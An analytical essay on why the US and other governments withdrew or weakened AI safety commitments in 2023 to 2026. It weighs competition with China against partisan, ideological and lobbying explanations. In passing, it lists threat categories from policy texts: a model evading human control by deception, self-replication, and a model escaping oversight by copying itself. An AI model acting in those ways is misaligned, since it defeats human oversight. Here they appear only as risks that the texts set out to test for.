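# Government retreat from AI safety commitments and the argument from competition with China, 2023 to 2026

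## What had governments promised on AI safety by the end of 2024?

AI safety policy consists of the laws, institutions and agreements that governments use to try to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of it dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. During 2023 and 2024, the United States, Britain and more than two dozen other countries, including China, promised to study the most capable AI systems and manage their dangers. From January 2025, several governments withdrew, weakened or renamed these commitments, and officials often gave competition with China as the reason. A change of party in the White House, lobbying by AI companies and the wish for economic growth also contributed.

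A *safety commitment* is a government's public promise, made through a law, order, institution or declaration, to test, limit or oversee AI for safety. A government *retreats* when it withdraws, weakens, delays or redirects a safety commitment it has made or formally proposed. This definition does not cover companies that drop their own safety policies.

President Joe Biden signed the two main American texts, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023 and the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024) a year later. The memorandum defines "AI safety" as the means by which people and organisations reduce harm from the malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents and unintended behaviour of AI models. It defines "AI security" more narrowly, as the protection of AI systems themselves against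 attack and theft.

### Frontier models and testing before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A model that counted as a frontier model in 2023 stops counting as one as better models appear.

In pre-deployment testing, a developer lets evaluators use a model before its public release. The evaluators try to get dangerous help or behaviour from it, such as instructions for making a pathogen or working code for a cyberattack. One common method is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and search for flaws. Testing before release matters most when a developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, because anyone who downloads them may be able to remove the safeguards.

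The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) warns that evaluations may miss some of a model's capabilities and may be unable to confirm that its safeguards work. British officials hoped the tests would give early warning of the worst risks, but did not intend to certify any system as safe.

### Executive Order 14110

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can cancel it alone. Donald Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code.

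Section 4.2 was the part of Biden's executive order that reached private companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register text defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

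Each company had to tell the government about its training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights and how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, companies had to report any tests they had already run in certain areas, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

Capability is hard to judge before a model exists, so the order used computing power as a provisional trigger for reporting. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetical steps), or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the location and total computing power of each cluster. This rule applied to machines in a single data centre, joined by fast connections, with a theoretical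 capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full capacity. Real training uses only part of the theoretical maximum. At a third of it, the same run would take about five weeks, so the rule covered sites able to train a reportable model within a month or two.

Section 4.2 required companies only to inform the government. It gave the government no power to order a test, delay a release or recall a model. A company that found alarming results had to report them, along with any steps it had taken in response, and could then release the model.

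In Section 4.2, Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities. Proposed regulations aren't binding until the agency finalizes them, so the order gave cloud companies notice of these duties but did not yet impose them.

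Most of the rest of section 4 consisted of instructions to agencies, with deadlines counted from the day of signature:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming it.
- The Department of Energy had the same 270 days to plan tools that could detect nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats in a model's output.
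- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI could help people make such weapons. Its report to the president was to include recommendations on "regulating or overseeing" the training and use of the models concerned.
- The White House science office had 180 days to design a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and similar material. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to make it a condition of their money that researchers buy from suppliers who follow the framework.
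- Agencies that regulate critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess what AI could do to the systems in their care, and had to repeat the exercise every year.
- The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways of labelling AI-generated content and 270 days to consult the public on models with freely available weights.

The last of these dates fell in July 2024, so the agencies had some months left before Biden's term ended. The entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying primarily to the government and only secondarily to business. That seems right for the order as a whole, although the reporting rule was the part most relevant to frontier models.

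### The two safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the UK AI Safety Institute at the summit. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, originally called the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

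The UK government gave the institute three initial functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. The early evaluations were to cover misuse by criminals or weapon-makers, harm to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of human control. Ministers said the institute was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. It had no legal right to see models, and companies shared information voluntarily.

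In its third progress report, the UK AI Safety Institute announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing and had 23 technical researchers, with plans for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Its paper *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* reports 22 partner organisations. The institute also housed the secretariat for an international scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the risks of advanced AI.

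In the same week, the White House set up an American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, the agency Biden had just assigned to work on testing guidelines. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, promised in the UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, that the two institutes would work "in lockstep".

The memorandum of October 2024 gave the US institute its most specific tasks. The White House made it the main point of contact for AI developers and told it to seek, within 180 days and "subject to private sector cooperation", voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, to act maliciously on its own, and to automate the building of other such models. The institute also had 180 days to issue guidance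 to developers on managing these risks, and 270 days to send the president a first annual report on its findings. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy were to build classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers.

All of these deadlines fell after Biden left office. The 180 days, counted from 24 October 2024, ran out in late April 2025, three months into the next administration. Much of the work the memorandum assigned to the institute was therefore still only planned at the end of 2024, and the incoming administration would decide whether to carry it out.

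### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the summit's joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control. The UK government (2023) highlighted the presence of both the United States and China. The declaration remains the only text of the period in which those two countries accepted the same language on frontier risk.

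The governments made modest commitments in response. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop policies in their own countries "as appropriate", to support a research network and to meet again in 2024. They placed responsibility for safety testing chiefly on developers and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The declaration has no enforcement clause. The governments also endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation in it, so they were interested in growth from the start.

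The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more detailed agreements than the first. Ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, and their leaders added a statement of intent to build a network for the science of AI safety. The next day, 27 countries and the European Union adopted a ministerial statement. China had signed at the first summit but signed none of these three texts, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Chinese officials attended and joined the discussion of safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

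In the ministerial statement, governments said they planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

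Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model approached that level. If safeguards could not keep a model's risk below that level, the company would not develop or release the model.

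The commitments were voluntary, however, and the companies set their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers' published frameworks, finds many of the pledges too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every best practice its peers used would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median score.

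### How firmly each commitment held

The commitments differ in whom they bound and in how easily a government or company could abandon them.

| Form | Main example at the end of 2024 | Whom it bound | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | European Union's AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | New legislation |
| Executive order or presidential memorandum | Executive Order 14110; the October 2024 memorandum | US agencies, and some companies through the order's reporting rule | A president's signature |
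| Institution | US and UK AI safety institutes | Their own staff; companies took part by choice | A decision by ministers or department heads |
| Voluntary pledge | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | The companies that agreed, by their word alone | A change of company policy |
| Declaration | Bletchley and Seoul declarations | Nobody in law | Inaction |

The table's top row has no American entry because Congress had passed no law requiring developers of frontier models to test them or report on them. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, though most of its duties had yet to take effect. The reporting rule in Biden's executive order got its legal authority from an older statute, but the decision to use that statute for AI was Biden's alone.

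The binding American rule only required companies to report information. But the most demanding promise of the period, to hold back a dangerous model, came from companies that nobody could compel to keep it.

### Competition with China before 2025

The Biden administration made these commitments while it was trying to slow China's progress in AI. In October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced export controls that restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened them in October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and again in December 2024.

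The October 2024 memorandum combines the two policies. The White House warned that without "responsible speed" the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", who were "working hard to catch up" and might soon spend more on research than American developers could match. These passages do not name China, but the memorandum refers to Biden's 2022 National Security Strategy, which called China the only competitor with both the intent and, increasingly, the power to reshape the international order. The remedies included easier visas for foreign AI specialists, faster permits for data centres and power lines, and better protection against espionage. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, a comment for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro (2024) took the memorandum as proof that the administration was serious about the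 danger of losing "the global AI race".

Biden's officials treated safety as a help to American competitiveness in AI, not a hindrance. They described testing infrastructure as essential to "preserving United States AI leadership", arguing that the country had led earlier technologies partly by developing the tests and standards that made them reliable. The executive order even contains a plan to promote safety principles among other nations, "including our competitors".

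Competition with China was already official policy when the United States made its safety commitments, so its existence alone cannot explain why a later government dropped them. Something else must have changed: the intensity of the competition, the judgment of how burdensome safety rules were, or the people making that judgment. Defenders of the race argument, which holds that safety rules must go because they would let China gain or take the lead, can fairly reply that the commitments of 2023 and 2024 required little of American companies. Their coexistence with the competition is therefore weak evidence that stricter rules could have coexisted with it. Stricter rules were a real prospect, since Biden had asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating models and had told other officials to prepare mandatory AI guidelines for critical infrastructure.

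## How can one tell a cause from a justification?

Officials who withdrew safety commitments often said that competition with China left them no choice. This could mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that the actual AI competition between the United States and China caused the change, and that the government would otherwise have kept the commitment. A weaker claim is that the government already wanted the change and the competition made it easier to defend, perhaps by winning over doubtful legislators. The weakest is that officials merely cited the competition, and would have withdrawn the commitment even if China had no AI industry.

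These claims differ over what the government would have done without the rivalry, which nobody can observe. A minister can sincerely believe the race argument and still have cancelled a rule for another reason, so sincerity doesn't show that the rivalry caused the decision. Whether the race argument is correct doesn't matter here either, because rivalry affects policy through what officials believe about it, and an exaggerated fear of China could cause a retreat just as a well-founded one could.

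### Process tracing

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to find out what caused a single event. *Process Tracing* (Bennett and Checkel, 2012) defines it as the analysis of evidence on processes, sequences and conjunctures of events within a case, to develop or test hypotheses about its causes. The term comes from cognitive psychology, where researchers around 1970 used it for the study of the steps people take to reach decisions. Alexander George brought it into political science in 1979.

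George and Bennett later illustrated the method with fifty dominoes lying flat on a table. The first domino may have knocked over the rest, but a gust of wind or a bump to the table could have left much the same scene. An investigator cannot rerun the fall, but can ask whether anyone heard the dominoes fall one after another, and look at how they lie. For a cancelled AI rule, the equivalent evidence is who first proposed cancelling it, when, in which drafts and over whose objections.

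*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence by what follows if the investigator finds it or fails to find it. Failing a "hoop" test eliminates a hypothesis, but passing one doesn't confirm it. If a murderer must have been in town that night, a suspect who was elsewhere is cleared, but one who was in town could still be innocent, since thousands of other people were there too. "Smoking-gun" evidence strongly supports a hypothesis if found, but its absence doesn't rule the hypothesis out. "Straw in the wind" evidence makes a hypothesis slightly more or less likely. "Doubly decisive" evidence, which confirms one hypothesis and eliminates all the others, is rare in the social sciences.

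Bennett and Checkel also warn against gathering evidence for a favourite explanation and considering others only when something does not fit. The warning applies equally to people who take officials at their word about China and to people who assume that the talk of China is a pretext.

### The alternative explanations

Five other causes could plausibly have produced a retreat from AI safety commitments, and each should leave its own kind of evidence.

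- Partisan reversal: a new government cancels a policy because its opponents made it. One would expect a campaign promise, a cancellation soon after the new government takes office, and similar treatment of the opponents' other policies.
- Ideology: officials object in principle to regulating new technology, or to what they think a safety body stands for. The same people should then oppose similar rules in fields where China is no competitor.
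- Lobbying: companies that would bear the cost of a rule persuade officials to drop it. The final text should follow the companies' requests, even on points that have no bearing on China.
- Growth policy: ministers want investment, jobs and higher productivity. They should make the same case for loosening rules outside AI.
- Trade pressure: another government threatens tariffs or offers a deal. The retreat should coincide with negotiations and concern the rules that the other government complained about.

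These causes can combine with each other and with rivalry. When a company tells a senator that a rule will give China the lead, it is using the race argument to lobby. The useful evidence is then how the senator responded when the same company complained only about its costs.

### The four tests

Four checks help to separate rivalry from these alternatives: timing, text, consistency and comparison.

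The timing test is whether the government made its decision before the Chinese advance that officials cite as the reason for it. Collier suggests beginning with a timeline, and for this test the date of the decision matters more than the date of the signature. If a party promised in July to repeal a rule and did so the next January, a Chinese model released in December did not cause the repeal. This is a hoop test, but failing it rules out only the particular event as a cause, because officials may have seen the advance coming or worried about China in general for years. If the decision came after the advance, the test shows only that the advance is a possible cause.

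The text test checks whether the legal document names China, and for which measures. An order might cite China in its paragraphs on export controls but not in the paragraph that ends safety testing. It would then be good evidence that competition with China was a cause of the export controls, but poor evidence that it was a cause of ending the testing. Indirect references also count, such as "strategic competitors" in the October 2024 memorandum.

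Even a text that names China repeatedly is weak evidence by itself, because its drafters wanted to persuade. Bennett and Checkel advise researchers to discount stated reasons when the speaker has a motive for giving them, and to treat public statements differently from private or classified ones. They give more weight to statements against interest. For example, the billionaire Warren Buffett is more convincing when he calls for higher taxes on the rich than a person of moderate income would be. By the same reasoning, an official who always disliked AI regulation and now cites China provides little evidence, and certainly less than one who helped write the rules and then gave them up, citing China.

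The consistency test checks whether a government also puts rivalry with China first in its other decisions. It resembles what Collier, following the political scientist James Mahoney, calls an auxiliary outcome, which is a side effect that a cause should also have produced. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", Holmes infers from some lame sheep that a horse's trainer had practised on them the operation he meant to perform on the horse. A government that gives up safety testing to stay ahead of China should likewise be making other sacrifices for the same end. It might spend more on research, admit more foreign specialists, or forbid sales that its own companies would like to make. Collier rates such evidence as usually a "straw in the wind", meaning that it is suggestive but not decisive. A run of contrary decisions proves more than a single one, which may only reflect disagreement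 between departments.

Comparing governments can help test whether rivalry with China caused a retreat. If some governments that face the same rival kept their commitments, rivalry alone was not enough to force a retreat. If others dropped theirs without any comparable rivalry, a retreat can happen for other reasons. Neither finding is conclusive because, as Bennett and Checkel point out, the cases may differ in some way the researcher has overlooked, and several paths can lead to the same outcome. For example, Britain could have retreated for the sake of growth and the United States because of China. Rivalry can also act indirectly, if Washington presses an ally to loosen its rules because the United States is competing with China.

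### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far a piece of evidence should change one's mind. In the form most useful here, it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one explanation ÷ its probability under the other)

In a hypothetical country, a new government cancels a rule on testing AI models and blames a neighbouring power's progress. A researcher assumes that the cause was either rivalry or partisan reversal, and at first considers them equally likely. She then finds that the winning party had promised the cancellation in its manifesto, before the neighbour had built anything impressive. She estimates a 60 per cent chance of finding such a promise if the motive was partisan and a 20 per cent chance if it was rivalry. The promise is three times as likely under partisan reversal, so the odds on rivalry fall from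 1:1 to 1:3, and its probability falls from 50 to 25 per cent.

Next she reads a speech in which the prime minister blames the neighbour. He would probably have given it under either explanation, so the probability stays at 25 per cent, and ten more such speeches would not change it. Finally someone leaks a memo in which an official who had supported the rule urges the cabinet to drop it because the neighbour has caught up. If that memo is four times as likely under the rivalry explanation as under the alternative, the odds become 4 to 3 and the probability rises to about 57 per cent.

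These numbers are illustrative. If the researcher had put the chances of the manifesto promise at 40 and 30 per cent, the probability of rivalry would have fallen only to 43 per cent, and there are no data to show which guess is better. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, favour the approach but concede that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". But Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports a colleague's remark that the analysis makes explicit the judgments researchers have to make anyway. Researchers still debate the method's benefits and drawbacks, and Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, are optimistic. Exact percentages would suggest more knowledge than anyone has about the retreats of 2023 to 2026, but it is still worth asking how likely the same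 evidence would be under another explanation.

Fairfield and Charman add that the alternative explanation must be specific. A suspect's glove at a murder scene is weaker evidence against the suspect if the alternative culprit is a bitter ex-spouse with access to the suspect's belongings than if it is a stranger. In the invented country, the manifesto promise counts against rivalry when the alternative is partisan reversal. It would do much less to support an explanation based on sudden trade pressure, because a tariff threat made the following year would not explain the earlier promise.

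### What race models predict

Theory gives some reason to expect that rivalry reduces caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

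Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety the leader can choose, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity doubles to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent.

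Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity between teams never increases the danger in any version of their model, and generally reduces it. If rivalry drove the retreats, then governments should have loosened their commitments as relations with China worsened and tightened them as relations improved. The model cannot show that this happened in any actual case. Its teams set their own precautions, whereas a government sets rules for companies that also compete with one another at home. The model also assumes that precautions always slow development, which Biden's officials denied when they presented testing as a support for American leadership. Even if precautions do slow development, teams have little reason to cut them when skill affects the outcome far more than risk-taking does. A duty to report test results slows a developer very little, so a race gives only a weak reason to abolish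 it. The model explains why competitors might cut precautions, but it offers little justification for doing so, because the result can be very dangerous for all of them.

The formula helps with the American case, where the competition began before the retreat and so cannot explain it alone. Defenders of the rivalry explanation can reply that the American lead may have shrunk. In the model, halving Δ lowers the leader's safety exactly as much as doubling *e*, so a narrowing gap could produce a retreat with no change in hostility. That reply is sound in principle, but anyone applying it to a particular decision has to show that the measured gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed by then, that officials knew it, and that they would otherwise have kept the rule.

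Another reply is that the new officials took the same rivalry more seriously than the old ones had. In that case, the election explains the timing of the change, and the existing rivalry would be a contributing cause because the new officials acted on it.

### The four grades

Rivalry and its alternatives can all be partly true, and Fairfield and Charman show how to handle that. Their example is a president who breaks a promise of protectionist policies, either to serve the voters' interests or to profit from corruption. Instead of forcing a choice between the two motives, they set out five hypotheses, running from predominantly one, through an equal mixture, to predominantly the other. A coarser scale suits the evidence on AI policy, which is thinner:

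- *Main cause*: without rivalry, the government would probably have kept the commitment.
- *Contributing cause*: other causes were also at work, but rivalry probably changed whether the retreat succeeded, when it came or how far it went.
- *Mostly justification*: the government would probably have made much the same change at much the same time, and rivalry served mainly to defend it.
- *Cannot be told*: the available evidence fits two or more of these grades about equally well.

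A change that a government already wanted can fall under either of the middle grades. Rivalry contributed if the race argument won votes that a bill needed to pass, but the argument was mostly justification if the bill would have passed anyway.

Most of the private papers that would best show which grade is right are still closed because the decisions are so recent. Bennett and Checkel note that missing evidence limits how confident anyone can be in an explanation, and they recommend predicting what the records will show once they open. If "mostly justification" is right, the papers will show officials settling on the change before they discussed China, or without discussing it much. If "main cause" is right, they will include drafts that kept the commitment until someone raised China's progress.

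## Why was the 2023 US executive order on AI revoked?

Donald Trump first promised to cancel Executive Order 14110 at a campaign rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, about a month after Biden signed it. Barton (2023) covered the rally for a local newspaper in *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*. Trump gave free speech as his reason. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he accused Biden's Secretary of Homeland Security of using AI to censor political speech. He said he would cancel the order on his first day back in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens".

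The Republican Party (2024) made the promise official in its election platform, which the platform committee approved on 8 July 2024 and the party's convention adopted a week later. In two sentences on AI, the party promised to repeal the "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

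Trump kept the promise on 20 January 2025 with *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's executive actions, including the AI order. His stated reasons for the whole list were diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and he gave none specific to AI.

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The three advisers had 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

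The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), adds that Trump was "fulfilling his promise" and that Biden's requirements would "threaten American technological leadership". It also wrongly credits the order of 23 January with the revocation. Trump had revoked Biden's order on 20 January, as he confirmed that March in a letter to the Speaker of the House, published as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

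The AI plank, the two executive orders and the fact sheet do not mention China. The nearest references are the words "dominance" and "leadership" in the texts of 23 January. But elsewhere in the same platform, Republicans named China and promised to end its favoured trading status, stop it from buying American property and industries, keep out Chinese vehicles and counter it militarily.

### What ended and what survived

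The revocation had a limited immediate effect because agencies had already done most of what Biden asked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* describes the tasks as "essentially completed" and the repeal as having "little substantive impact". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) that the reports had been written and anyone could build on them.

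The main loss was the reporting rule for frontier models. Axios (2025) reported that the requirement to share safety-test results with the government was "now gone", and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said that both the submission of tests and the unfinished regulations were gone. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that little is publicly known about how the confidential exchanges worked, so nobody outside government can say how much information was lost.

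The Commerce Department had meanwhile been trying to put the reporting duty into a regulation. In September 2024, its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a draft, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which also covered large computing clusters and was open for public comment until 11 October. According to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Biden's officials left office without issuing a final version. Trump then froze all pending regulations on his first day, which stopped this one. In February 2026, an unofficial tracker still showed no final rule.

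| Biden-era measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Companies' duty to report safety tests | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Proposed Commerce Department regulation on the same reports | Frozen, with no sign of a final rule by February 2026 |
| Proposed regulation on foreign customers of US cloud companies | Frozen |
| Finished reports and guidelines, such as NIST's profile of generative AI risks | Remained available |
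| Memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI | In force until revised; Trump allowed 60 days for the revision |
| National security memorandum of October 2024 | In force but under review |
| US AI Safety Institute | Stayed open |
| Pilot project giving researchers computing power and data | Not cancelled; scheduled to run until January 2026 |
| Order of 14 January 2025 on data centres | Kept at first, then revoked in July 2025 |

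The AI Safety Institute survived because Commerce had created it under its own older powers, so cancelling Biden's order did not close it.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued the memoranda on agencies' own use of AI. Under Biden, OMB had required agencies to stop using AI tools unless they could show that the tools were not harming the public (Fortune, 2025). Trump ordered a revision, but some of the oversight remained. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), OMB still tells agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and to report any waivers they grant under its newer memorandum, M-25-21. The government therefore continued to collect information about its own AI after it had stopped requiring any from the companies building frontier models.

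### DeepSeek and the timing test

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the order. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek claimed that R1 was "on par" with OpenAI's technology, according to The Washington Times (2025), which reported the release and the revocation together. A week later, Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

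The release of DeepSeek's R1 could not have caused the revocation. Trump had promised to revoke the order more than thirteen months before the model appeared, and his party had adopted the promise six months before. Officials must also have compiled the list of 78 actions to be revoked before inauguration day.

There is no sign that R1 influenced the order of 23 January, although the three days between the model's release and the order were long enough to change a short text. The order mostly carried out a revocation that had already happened, and Trump made his "wake-up call" remark four days after signing it. DeepSeek more plausibly influenced decisions later in 2025, including the Action Plan, which officials were still writing when the model became famous.

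Worry about China was older than R1, however, and some of the people closest to Trump's campaign had already tied it to Biden's order.

### The case for rivalry

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, made the race argument on a podcast in the summer of 2024 while explaining his support for Trump. Fortune (2024) quotes his fear that "we're going to deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while "China lights up on this". He had criticised the safety oversight in Biden's order, specifically the part that exposed the most powerful models to government scrutiny. His business partner Ben Horowitz read out the Republican plank, said it "sounds like a good plan to me", and added that they had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner.

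In the week of the convention, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) reported that Trump's allies were preparing an AI plan for a second term. They wanted a series of large projects to develop military technology and an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". The plan also included industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect systems from foreign adversaries, according to the Benton Institute's *Trump allies draft AI order to launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for defense*. This draft is probably the best documentary evidence for the rivalry explanation, because Trump's allies combined deregulation and military competition in one plan while they were outside government and had no revocation to defend.

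Other critics agreed. The Washington Examiner wrote that summer that opponents of Biden's order thought it endangered American dominance over "rivals like China". Once in office, Trump made the national security adviser one of the three officials in charge of the review and listed national security among the aims of his policy. A government that wants "global AI dominance" presumably has a competitor in mind, and China was the obvious one. On this reading, it matters little that China wasn't named, because readers in Washington would have known which country was meant.

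I would expect more from the texts, however, if rivalry had been the main motive.

Trump first publicly promised to revoke the order in Cedar Rapids, citing censorship. The Republican platform mentioned China in its passages on trade, cars and defence, but not in its passage on AI.

The treatment of the cloud regulation is also hard to reconcile with a policy built around China. Reports on foreign customers would have helped Washington notice a Chinese company training a powerful model on American hardware. A president concerned mainly with China had good reason to exempt this proposal from the freeze, but the freeze stopped it along with the rest. Because the freeze was general and temporary, the failure to exempt the proposal may have been an oversight, but it suggests that nobody sorted Biden's AI measures by their effect on China before halting them.

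The race argument also depends on the order having slowed American companies down, and the order's opponents gave few details of how it had. Fortune pointed out that Trump's new order did not identify which existing policies were hindering AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, supported the new administration's approach and called Biden's order too long. But he "strongly" agreed with some parts of it and declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer what in it was harmful.

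### Partisan reversal

The revocation is consistent with a partisan reversal. Trump had promised it in his campaign, and he revoked the AI order within hours of taking office. He used the same document to revoke Biden's orders on prescription drug prices, policing and the census, which have no connection with competition in AI.

The content of Biden's order supports the same conclusion, because much of it resembled Trump's own earlier policy. Trump had signed orders on AI in 2019 and 2020, during his first term. The first told agencies to protect "civil liberties, privacy and American values". Givens said that Biden had built on these themes, and a policy executive at BSA, a trade association for software companies, told Fortune that there was "a lot of similarity" between the two administrations. In December 2024, Axios (2024) predicted that the promised repeal would be "more of a rebrand".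 Instead, Trump cancelled the whole order, including the parts he had once favoured, and Axios reported that there was no new language to replace it.

Partisanship alone does not explain Trump's decisions that week, because he kept an order Biden had signed six days before leaving office that opened federal land to AI data centres. "That sounds to me like it's something that I would like," he said when reporters asked him about it. Shivaram (2025), in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*, treated this as an exception to Trump's broader reversal of Biden's policies. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggested that Trump kept the order because he wanted the AI industry to grow. Rivalry with China would also fit that choice. Counsel Stack records that Trump revoked the data-centre order six months later, on 23 July 2025, in an order of his own.

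### Objections to rules on bias and to presidential power

Complaints about ideology recur, from censorship in the Cedar Rapids speech to "Radical Leftwing ideas" in the platform and "engineered social agendas" in the order of 23 January. They had some basis, since Biden had told agencies to guard against AI that worsened discrimination. By July 2024 his order had contributed to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes, according to Defense One (2024). Some of Trump's allies, including Elon Musk, linked such measures to "woke AI", their name for chatbots with a liberal bias. The free-speech complaint was weaker, because Biden's order did not restrict speech.

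Republicans probably wanted the order gone because they disliked its rules on bias, and the requirement to report safety tests ended with it because it was in the same document. But that dislike cannot by itself explain why Trump ended the reporting, which dealt with biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers, since he could have cancelled only the provisions on discrimination.

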